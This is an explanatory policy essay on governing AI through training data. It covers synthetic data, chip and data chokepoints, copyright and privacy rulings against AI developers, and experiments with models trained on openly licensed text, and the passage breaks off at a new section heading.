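# Training data as a means of governing AI after synthetic data, self-play and distillation

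## What would it mean to govern AI through its training data?

Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which an AI model learns. A language model starts out as a very large set of random numbers, its parameters, and gains its abilities as a training program adjusts those numbers to fit examples. Data is one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with computing power and algorithms, and since 2023 several groups of researchers have proposed governing AI through it. They reason that a government, a public body or a large enough group of authors that controls what goes into a model has some influence over what the model produces, or can at least charge for the data.

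However, developers depend less on other people's writing than they did when the first of these proposals appeared. Models now generate a growing share of training data, and they also learn a good deal from practice. How much this weakens the proposals depends on what models learn from at each stage of training.

### What each stage of training uses

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them copied from the public internet, and learns to predict the next one. *Controllable AI* (2026), a mathematical treatment of generative models, describes the resulting base model as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet fitted to any particular task.

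Post-training follows pretraining and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. This mostly brings out abilities the model already has and teaches it the right form of reply. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The grader may approximate human preferences or run a mechanical check, such as whether a proof is valid or a piece of code passes its tests. Formally, the developer looks for the parameters θ that maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over attempts x produced by the model with those parameters. Because the model produces the attempts itself, the developer has to obtain only the tasks and the grader, and a publisher has no text to withhold, unlike in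 pretraining, where the text comes from other people.

The stages of training use very different amounts of data. *Olmo 3* (2025) is the training report for an unusually open family of models, which the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter version and 45 billion in post-training for the family, less than 1% as many. Between these stages came midtraining, which used a further 150 billion tokens of specialised material. Midtraining can be much larger, as with SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, which had 3.2 trillion tokens of it after 8 trillion of ordinary pretraining. Neither Olmo 3 nor SmolLM3 is a frontier model, and frontier companies seldom publish such figures.

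Midtraining has become normal for models that write software. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, many of them from long records of software agents at work. In the paper's experiment, 500 billion such tokens raised a model's scores by 3.8, 7.0 and 3.5 points on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software faults, compared with the same model given identical fine-tuning but no midtraining. A small share of agent records gave clear gains on top of natural data, so the new material supplemented human-written text but did not replace it.

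Training data used to be mostly things people had written for each other. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes how developers now also use data that AI systems generate and data that companies commission solely for training. A rule about copying web pages doesn't directly cover either of these newer sources.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that pretraining is especially sensitive to policies on access to data. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, although developers have also continued to train larger models. These findings are a problem for anyone who hopes to govern AI through data, because the stage most exposed to outside control accounts for a shrinking share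 of progress. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, stresses that this kind of training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." A model has to produce a decent answer before a grader can reward it, and pretraining makes decent answers likely. Pretraining's small share of recent gains therefore does not make its text dispensable, and may only mean that developers already have enough of it.

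### Levers and chokepoints

A lever is anything a government or rights holder can grant, withhold or condition to change what AI developers do, such as a copyright licence or an export permit. A chokepoint is a stronger kind of lever, over an input that developers need, that few parties supply and that can be withheld. Many levers are not chokepoints but can still be useful.

Whether controlling an input is an effective way to govern AI depends on three conditions. Developers must need the input and have no good substitute for it. Someone must have both the authority and the practical ability to withhold it. And outsiders must be able to check how it is used, because a rule that nobody can check won't restrain developers who are willing to break it.

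Advanced chips meet all three conditions unusually well, and they are the standard people judge data by. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) starts from the importance of computing power to frontier models and then compares the inputs to AI on four properties. The table gives the paper's ratings and matches each property to the condition it bears on.

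| Property | Chips | Data | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | An outsider can check its use |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | An outsider can check its use |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Someone can withhold it |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Someone can withhold it |

The ratings for chips rest on physical facts. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power, and the paper cites an estimate that there were only about 140 data centres of the largest class in 2023. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Two users also cannot both use a chip's full capacity at once.

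Data has none of these advantages. Once someone has downloaded a file, they can copy and share it at almost no cost, even after the original host takes it down. Sastry and colleagues discuss this as the "copy problem". Societies try to limit copying through intellectual property, contracts and criminal law, but all of these are weaker across national borders. Sastry and colleagues give the cautionary example of an algorithm, the RSA encryption method, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s.

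The "medium" rating for excludability averages over two very different situations. An owner can quite effectively withhold a dataset that has never been published, but not one they put on the open web ten years ago. If frontier developers now need more unpublished data and less published data, the rating for the data they need should go up, which a table from early 2024 would not show.

Controls on chips also have gaps. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that computing power shows that training took place but not on what data, and concludes that controls on chips and data have to work together. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that limits on chips will become less effective anyway. In their model, each increase in computing power reduces prediction error by less, so a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 eventually comes close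 to the leaders. They suggest that regulators may need new targets, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. Their conclusion about chip limits holds for models that all learn from the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models that train on their own synthetic data or on practice that adapts to them, and this kind of training also makes data harder to govern.

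### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who want to control training data want quite different things from it, and an objection that sinks one aim may leave another untouched.

Some want to slow general capability, so that frontier models arrive later or are weaker. This is the hardest goal to achieve through data, because restricting data works only if developers cannot find an adequate substitute for what they lose, and the supply of text is large. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens for the world's total stock of text, compared with roughly 15 trillion used to train the leading models of the time. A newspaper group that withdrew its archive would barely shrink the total, though the quality of the remaining text might suffer more.

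A narrower aim is to keep one dangerous ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, out of a model that is otherwise as capable as before. The relevant data may be small and specialised, and its content matters more than its volume. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) uses this point to argue against laws that single out models by size. Its main example is a test in which a model must outline the object that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. A small specialist can therefore beat a large generalist at the specialist's own task. But outlining objects is very different from helping to make a weapon, and the result does not show that removing the obvious documents will keep an ability out of a general model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)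 says that researchers still cannot characterise well how the contents of training data relate to the abilities that emerge from it.

The remaining aim is to attach conditions to the use of data, such as consent, payment or disclosure. These conditions succeed if authors agreed, the data was paid for or the public was told, even if the resulting model is the same. Law has gone further toward this aim than toward the others. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that China lets developers train only on data with a lawful source, and that EU law requires the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. A legal duty can be enough to secure consent and disclosure, provided that someone can check compliance. Payment is less straightforward, because the negotiated price depends on what the developer would lose by walking away, and therefore on how much it needs the data.

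### The main proposals

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) made an early proposal, and the most ambitious one, for attaching conditions to training data. It called for a national data trust, a public body whose trustees would manage training data on behalf of everyone who had helped to create it. An author who withdraws alone has no bargaining power, because a few documents make no measurable difference to a model, but a trust could bargain for all authors together. The trust would scrape the web, collect ratings and examples from the paid workers who produce human feedback, and license all this data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. That money could support artists or the websites that models draw on.

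Chan and colleagues thought it infeasible to ban scraping outright, so their plan relies heavily on checks. The trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data, and a model trained on that data would reproduce the responses. Developers would also give the trust a series of saved versions of the model, with a record of the data used between them, so that it could rerun selected stretches of training and see whether the results matched. A cloud provider would then confirm that the model in public use was the one the trust had examined. Chan and colleagues conceded that the planted signals might not work reliably, that the reruns would be expensive and that no method yet offered a formal guarantee. Reinforcement learning makes the reruns harder because the model generates the data during training.

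They also foresaw the larger problem. If model-generated data became good enough to replace human data, the trust would have less bargaining power, so they advised setting it up early.

In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) moved the emphasis from compensation to safety. They treat data as a supply chain that runs from producers through aggregators and vendors to model developers, and look for a way to intervene at each link. They collect ten existing mechanisms and develop five new ones. Producers would plant canary tokens, unique strings that reveal when a model has trained on a document. Developers would filter malicious content out of their datasets. Developers and vendors would report what their datasets contain, and both the datasets and the programs that generate data would be better secured. Vendors would have to verify who their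 customers are, as banks do.

Three of the five (reporting, security and customer checks) apply most naturally to data that companies exchange or store themselves. Their strength is that they do not depend on regaining control of the open web. But the paper acknowledges that data is easy to copy and hide, and that a developer can evade supply-chain controls by generating synthetic data covertly.

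Governing training data through its supply chain assumes that separate parties handle the data, so regulators can apply rules when it passes from one to another. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) note in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* that one firm can generate synthetic data, process it and train on it, and the chain "becomes degenerate". That leaves regulators without a sale to license or a vendor to inspect.

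They nevertheless regard synthetic data as a new lever. Developers could generate deceptive or hostile examples in bulk and train models to withstand them, fill gaps where real data is sparse, and write text that reinforces chosen values. These may well be good ideas, but the paper offers no experiments of its own, and the incentives it describes for reinforcing values are commercial ones, namely better products and fewer scandals. A practice that developers adopt for profit does not yet give anyone else a lever, though it would if a government could require it and check the result. The plan for reinforcing values is more promising in one respect, because it starts from a small, carefully chosen set of seed text. If that text comes from outside the firm, someone might still be able to withhold it or set terms for its use.

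Caputo, writing in February 2025, was more sceptical about general capability because he thought data was unlikely to be the main obstacle to frontier progress, particularly as synthetic methods improved. He also observed that a company that can turn computing power into training data is limited by chips instead of data, so chips would regain some of the importance that data lost. He saw more hope for governing specialised data that turns out to be necessary for particular abilities. A government could require companies that train on this kind of data, for example sensitive biological material, to report it and submit their models to tests. Alternatively, a public or private custodian could hold the data and admit only vetted researchers, much as happens now with sensitive nuclear and biological work. Both approaches aim only to keep dangerous abilities in check, and both depend on the specialised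 data being hard to replace.

### Three possible answers

One possible answer is that training data no longer offers a way to govern AI. On this view, data once constrained frontier developers but stopped doing so when models began to write their own text and set their own problems. The evidence would be frontier models that reach the same level with little or no new human material, and developers that lose nothing when rights holders refuse them permission to use a work.

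Another answer is that controlling data could still be a way to govern AI, but the data that matters has changed. Developers would still need inputs they cannot make for themselves, such as seed text, expert-written tasks and graders, specialised scientific records, or the answers of another company's stronger model. Many of these are private, which makes them easier to withhold than a web page. Signs of this would be high prices, exclusive contracts and lawsuits over those inputs, together with a measurable loss for developers who go without them.

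The third answer is that controlling data was never a way to control general capability. Too many copies of public text already existed, and too much of it was interchangeable, for anyone to ration it, so synthetic data did not reduce anyone's control over general capability. The most direct test of this answer is how much worse a model performs when trained without protected text. If the loss was always small, synthetic data matters less than either side supposes, and the questions that remain are about dangerous abilities and the terms on which developers use other people's work.

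## What can copyright and privacy law keep out of a training run?

Most proposals for governing AI through its data need a new institution or statute. But authors and ordinary people can already bring claims under copyright and privacy law, and they have brought dozens since 2023. A successful claim doesn't necessarily keep material out of a model, though. A court or regulator may forbid training on it, delay the training for some months, or allow it and make the developer pay.

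### Three points at which a developer can infringe copyright

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and adapt a work. A developer can infringe that right by obtaining a copy, for example by downloading a book from a pirate site. It can infringe again during training, which requires loading and duplicating the text. The finished model may also reproduce the text, or something very close to it, when a user asks.

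A developer can win at one of these points and lose at another, and some losses are much easier to remedy than others. It can cure unlawful acquisition by buying a copy, and deal with most infringing output by filtering what the model shows to users. Only a successful claim against the training itself would force it to get permission or do without the work.

In the United States the main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an industry association's case for the developers, lists the four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Purpose and market effect have decided the AI cases so far, according to Ohio State University Libraries' comparison of the early rulings. To assess purpose, judges ask whether the use is "transformative",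 meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end from the original.

### What American courts have decided

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built up a library of books by buying printed copies, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages, and by downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had paid for were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the piracy claims would continue towards trial.

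Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'* (The Law Reporters) describes as the largest known copyright payout in US history. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept the models it had trained. Buying the same books at $30 a copy would have cost less than $15 million. The settlement made piracy very expensive, but the ruling behind it added almost nothing to the cost of training itself.

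Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by a group of authors over Meta's Llama models. Chhabria thought that a model could flood the market with competing books even if none of them were copies, and that this "market dilution" could defeat fair use. Meta won because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of such dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, sums up the holding as training being "usually not fair use", with Meta prevailing because of "poor lawyering" on the other side.

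The two judges disagree about what kind of harm counts. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing writers, which in his view is not a harm copyright exists to prevent. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce far more than a class of children. Neither ruling binds other courts, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each depended on the record before the judge. The *Kadrey* ruling did not stop or delay Meta's training or make Meta pay for it, though some other claims in the case remain.

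By February 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. But in the first appeal, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write of each point of law, were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw.

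How far the decision reaches is disputed. Ross's tool was not generative and only returned passages from existing court opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the hearing that Ross had also used fairly uncreative text and competed more directly with its opponent than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do with theirs. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expect to test its reasoning in the pending suits almost at once. Madigan (2026) gives the rights holders' view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills goes further and reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That is much broader than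 Montgomery-Reeves's summary, which relies on direct competition and similar purpose. On the narrower reading, a newspaper suing over a chatbot that answers questions about the news has a better argument than a novelist does.

Ross closed in early 2021, before the ruling, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A lawsuit can evidently put a small developer out of business long before a court decides the case, but it hardly threatens a company that can pay $1.5 billion.

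The next big decision will come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases of the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). By one count, the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has sided with the developers, telling Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

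Much of the argument is about licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told Stein that robust markets for AI training licences already exist, so unlicensed training deprives authors of income. Sag (2026) replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that companies buy many of these licences to gain access to material or avoid being sued, which doesn't establish a wider market, and that licensing the whole internet is impossible. Because developers buy some licences for fear of losing in court, a ruling on whether a market exists would also affect that market. Counting those licences as evidence would help bring about the loss developers fear, while ignoring them would remove a reason to buy more.

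Even if the publishers win, their work might still end up in future models. CCIA, arguing for OpenAI, says that a loss could require OpenAI to pay damages and licence fees for later use, which could "affect, delay, or restrict" the development of models. In its complaint, The New York Times demands a harsher remedy, the destruction of every model and training set that contains its articles. US copyright law allows this remedy but does not require it.

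Courts have been reluctant to block training before a final ruling. Music publishers led by Universal asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to bar Anthropic from training on their lyrics while their case went ahead. She refused because the request was too broad and the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*. Anthropic had promised to keep the filters that stop Claude from reciting lyrics, but TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* notes that this promise did not cover training.

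Judge Lee heard the fair-use arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule on them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" at a second hearing. In early November she dismissed a separate set of claims over more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic has released several generations of Claude in the three years since the suit began.

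### Europe: a right to refuse, and a song stored in a model

European law has a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, rather than a general fair-use defence. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable, such as an instruction to web crawlers in a site's files. Research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

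On paper, the opt-out is the only copyright measure that lets an owner refuse in advance, without suing. In practice, opting out today doesn't remove a copy that a developer made lawfully last year, and a publisher can't easily opt out on behalf of everyone who has quoted or reposted its articles. An opt-out can also fail because of its form. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that assembles image datasets, partly because the photo agency's reservation was written in ordinary prose and had not been machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. For large publishers, the opt-out mostly works as a way to start negotiations, since they can sell the permission they have withheld.

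The Munich Regional Court was much stricter in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple requests could get ChatGPT to repeat the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word. In November 2025 the court held that the lyrics were stored in the model's parameters and that storing them there was a reproduction. The court reasoned that the mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not a lasting copy inside the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, since users had asked only simple questions. OpenAI appealed.

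The Munich judgment treats the model itself as a place where a copy can exist, a question American judges have said less about and on which European courts disagree. A week earlier, in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, the High Court in London had found that an image model's parameters were not an "infringing copy" because the model didn't store the pictures. The Munich approach gives rights holders a claim against a model that has memorised their work, wherever it was trained, if the developer offers it in Germany, but not against a model that learned from the work without memorising it. A developer could respond by paying GEMA or by removing duplicate texts, since repetition is a major cause of memorisation. The judgment therefore does little to stop training on lyrics in general.

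### What privacy law asks of a developer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if it is already public. Scraping the web for training text therefore counts as "processing" and needs one of the six legal grounds the regulation lists. Consent is the best known, but a developer can't ask hundreds of millions of strangers for it. In practice companies use "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they have a lawful purpose, that they need the personal data for it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Those people may also object. Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters needs a further, narrower justification, which is hard to provide when scraping the web in bulk.

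In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024. The opinion accepted that legitimate interests could justify training on personal data, case by case, and listed measures that would help, such as leaving out certain sites or letting people opt out before training starts. It treated a trained model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

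The Board then considered models that developers had trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in the model, regulators should judge its later use case by case, and another company that adopts the model should check how it was built. If the developer makes the model anonymous before use, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful. Regulators can still fine the developer for the breach and order it to erase the unlawful data or, in a serious case, the model. They can therefore stop a model, but anonymization gives developers a fairly generous way to avoid this.

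Regulators have made more modest use of their powers. In June 2024 Meta postponed plans to train on the public posts of its European users after a request from the Irish regulator, which supervises it. It went ahead in May 2025 with a clearer notice and a simpler objection form, and a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to block it. The delay lasted about eleven months and affected one source of data, and Meta kept releasing Llama models in the meantime. The Irish regulator secured a permanent restriction on a small amount of data from X, Elon Musk's social network, which agreed in 2024 never to train its Grok model on European posts it had collected over three months of that year.

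Italy's regulator acted earlier and more forcefully, ordering OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy on the ground that it had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data for training. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later it restored the service with added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to training, but it did not retrain the model. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to settle on a legal basis before training, and ordered it to run a public information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In the end, the case interrupted sales of one product in one country for a month and left OpenAI with no fine for the training.

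In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, subject to the same balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It would also allow sensitive data to remain in a training set after reasonable efforts to remove it. Neither change can take effect until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The first would mostly remove uncertainty, since the European Data Protection Board had already accepted legitimate interests in principle. The second would matter more, because large-scale training is currently hardest to defend when scraped text contains sensitive data.

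### American orders to destroy models

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but its consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. When a company has built a model on data it obtained or kept unlawfully, the FTC has made it delete the model as well as the data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and European regulators have mostly only talked about it.

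| Company and year | What it did with the data | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Developed face recognition from users' photos and kept pictures from closed accounts | The photos, the face data and models developed from them |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
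| Ring, 2023 | Let staff view customers' home videos and used the videos to develop algorithms | Data, models and algorithms derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Ran face recognition in shops that wrongly flagged customers as thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

These orders are the clearest cases of a data rule that stops a model outright, but the companies agreed to them in settlements, and the models were small and specialised. A company could delete a face-recognition system and replace it within months. A frontier model costs vastly more, and any unlawful data is likely to be a tiny fraction of its training data, so an agency would have to decide whether one bad source justifies destroying everything built on the rest. The threat may still influence developers, because one that could lose an entire model has good reason to keep doubtful personal data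 out, even if it thinks the risk is small.

### Does a claim survive when a model rewrites the text?

Everything so far assumes that the developer trains on the disputed text itself. A developer could instead have a model restate a newspaper article as an encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers, and train only on the result. Critics call this data laundering. The technologist Andy Baio used the phrase in 2022 about companies that obtained datasets through university researchers, which distanced the companies from how the data had been collected. Using a model to rewrite an article similarly distances the developer from the article's author.

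Copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts. Anyone may read a report of an election and write their own account of who won. If a rewritten text keeps the facts but none of the wording or structure, the original author probably has no claim on it. Fiction is harder to paraphrase without infringing, because a paraphrase keeps the characters and detailed plot, which are also protected. Copyright also covers close imitation of an author's sentences.

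The closest thing to a ruling on this is the Ross case, in which people did the rewriting. Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence and, when refused, bought question-and-answer memos that another company had distilled from the headnotes, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts. Montgomery-Reeves writes that the supplier, LegalEase, produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question, often based on a headnote, and four to six passages from court opinions that answered it well or badly. No one holds copyright in the opinions, so the dispute was about the questions.

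The trial judge took it as strong evidence of copying when a question looked "more like a headnote than it does like the underlying judicial opinion", as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes with closely matching questions, and the judge found the copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 of them. Having an intermediary paraphrase the headnotes after Thomson Reuters refused a license did not protect Ross. It also didn't help that the finished search engine never showed a headnote to anyone. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, which tracks the case, lists that issue as one of the two questions on appeal, and Ross lost on both.

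The Ross case is an obstacle for anyone who thinks that rewriting a text removes copyright problems, but a smaller one than it looks. On appeal Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase had copied the headnotes, or that it was responsible for LegalEase's actions, so the judges never had to decide how far a paraphrase must move from its source. The headnotes that counted were also the ones the memos had followed closely. A developer can tell a model to change the wording and order, combine several sources, and discard anything that still overlaps with the original.

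Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the "merger" doctrine badly wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be stated in only a few ways, since otherwise the first person to write it down would own the idea. The objection also matters for synthetic training text, which often consists of short factual statements, where merger ought to apply most. If courts protect those statements too, rewritten text will have to differ more from its source to be legally safe.

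Rights holders can also object to the copy a developer makes when it feeds a whole article to a model to be rewritten. Developers defend ordinary training by saying that they extract statistical patterns and that nobody reads the copies. This defense fits rewriting less well, because rewriting produces a readable substitute with the same content, which looks more like making a digest than studying language. A court might also see rewriting as a way to get around an owner's refusal to license the work, as it was for Ross.

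Developers can answer that the rewritten text never reaches the public either, and that copyright law wants people to restate facts in new words. Sag's brief helps them, since he argues that judges should decide whether training is transformative by looking at what the model produces in realistic use. Under present law, developers seem to have the better case for loose rewriting of factual text, and authors for close paraphrase and for fiction. The European exception covers automated analysis that generates "information" from text, but it is unclear whether that includes producing a new version of the text. If it doesn't, a developer in Europe would need permission to rewrite a work even if the author has never opted out.

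Unlawful acquisition is a separate matter, and rewriting does much less to cure it. On Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic was wrong to build its pirated library whatever it did with the books afterwards, so having a model paraphrase each one first would have made no difference. Sag instead treats doubtful sources as part of the question of market harm, not as a separate use, which would let a developer argue that the harm was slight. The Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated copies to weigh heavily against fair use as a whole. Either way, the seed text needs a lawful source, which gives some power to owners who keep their material behind a paywall or other lock. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 also claim that it got around technical protections on their sites. Such a claim concerns how the developer got access, and doesn't depend on how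 closely any resulting text resembles the articles.

Unlike copyright, privacy law protects the information itself. If an article says that a named woman had cancer, every paraphrase that keeps her name keeps the personal data. Changing the name may not be enough, since she might still be identifiable from her job and her town. The rewriting is itself processing that needs a legal ground, and a model that invents details can create false personal data about a real person, contrary to the GDPR's accuracy requirement. Rewriting can help protect privacy if the developer uses it to remove references to people altogether, but a pipeline that aims only to avoid copying sentences won't do that.

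The American deletion orders go further still. The FTC made Everalbum delete models developed "in whole or in part" with face data taken from users. That test depends on how a model was made, so it applies even if no trace of the original data remains. If the FTC applied the same wording to a language model, rewriting the unlawful data before training would be no defence, because the rewritten text would also come from that data. The agency has not tried this with synthetic text, and it would have to prove the connection from records that the developer holds.

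## How much does a model lose when protected text is left out?

Copyright protects almost everything people write. A rule that kept protected text out of training would leave developers with very old works, government documents and whatever authors have licensed for anyone to reuse. A milder rule, like the European opt-out, would remove only text whose owners have refused. Researchers have trained models under both kinds of rule and compared them with models trained on everything. Their models are far smaller than frontier models, but the experiments measure a loss that both sides in court mostly just assert.

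### Models trained only on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text, mostly English, that is out of copyright or under a licence letting anyone reuse it for any purpose. It comes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court opinions, old books, Wikipedia, open-source code and transcripts of YouTube videos. They rejected several well-known datasets because people often repost others' work under a licence they had no right to give. They also rejected text written by models, because the licence such text can carry is unsettled if the model learned from unlicensed work.

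The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters each on a cleaned version of the collection. Comma v0.1-1T was trained on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. The table compares Comma v0.1-1T with Meta's original LLaMA, which is the same size and was trained on the same number of tokens, but its training data came from ordinary web pages and books, some of them pirated. The table also includes Qwen3 8B, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to show what a much longer training run achieves.

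| | Comma v0.1-1T | LLaMA 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Average of eleven tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 71.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 94.5 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in an everyday scene) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (practical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

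Comma scored slightly higher than LLaMA on average across eleven tests. The two-trillion-token version also beat Llama 2, by 57.4 to 55.8, though DeepSeek LLM scored 58.8 with the same number of training tokens. Comma's lead over LLaMA comes from the two programming tests; on the other nine, it averages 58.9 against LLaMA's 59.9. Open-source code is plentiful, so a model restricted to open licences can still train on a lot of it.

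LLaMA is also a fairly weak baseline, because it dates from early 2023 and developers have since become much better at filtering web text. Kandpal and colleagues made a stricter comparison by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of web pages chosen without regard to licence, averaged 43.7, compared with 40.8 for the one trained on Comma's data and 37.6 for the one trained on Common Corpus. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection about the same size as Comma's, built with support from the French culture ministry. It covers more languages and therefore holds much less English, which is a disadvantage in English tests.

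In the fairest comparison available, using only open text therefore lowers scores by about three points, but the loss is very uneven. The Comma data did slightly better than FineWeb on MMLU (29.5 to 29.1) and much worse on HellaSwag (39.9 to 48.2). Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work that found HellaSwag scores depend on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile hardly contains. The people who write those pages are mostly not the publishers now in court. If the law required licences, model performance might suffer most in areas where nobody is organised to sell them.

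### How much of the web has closed

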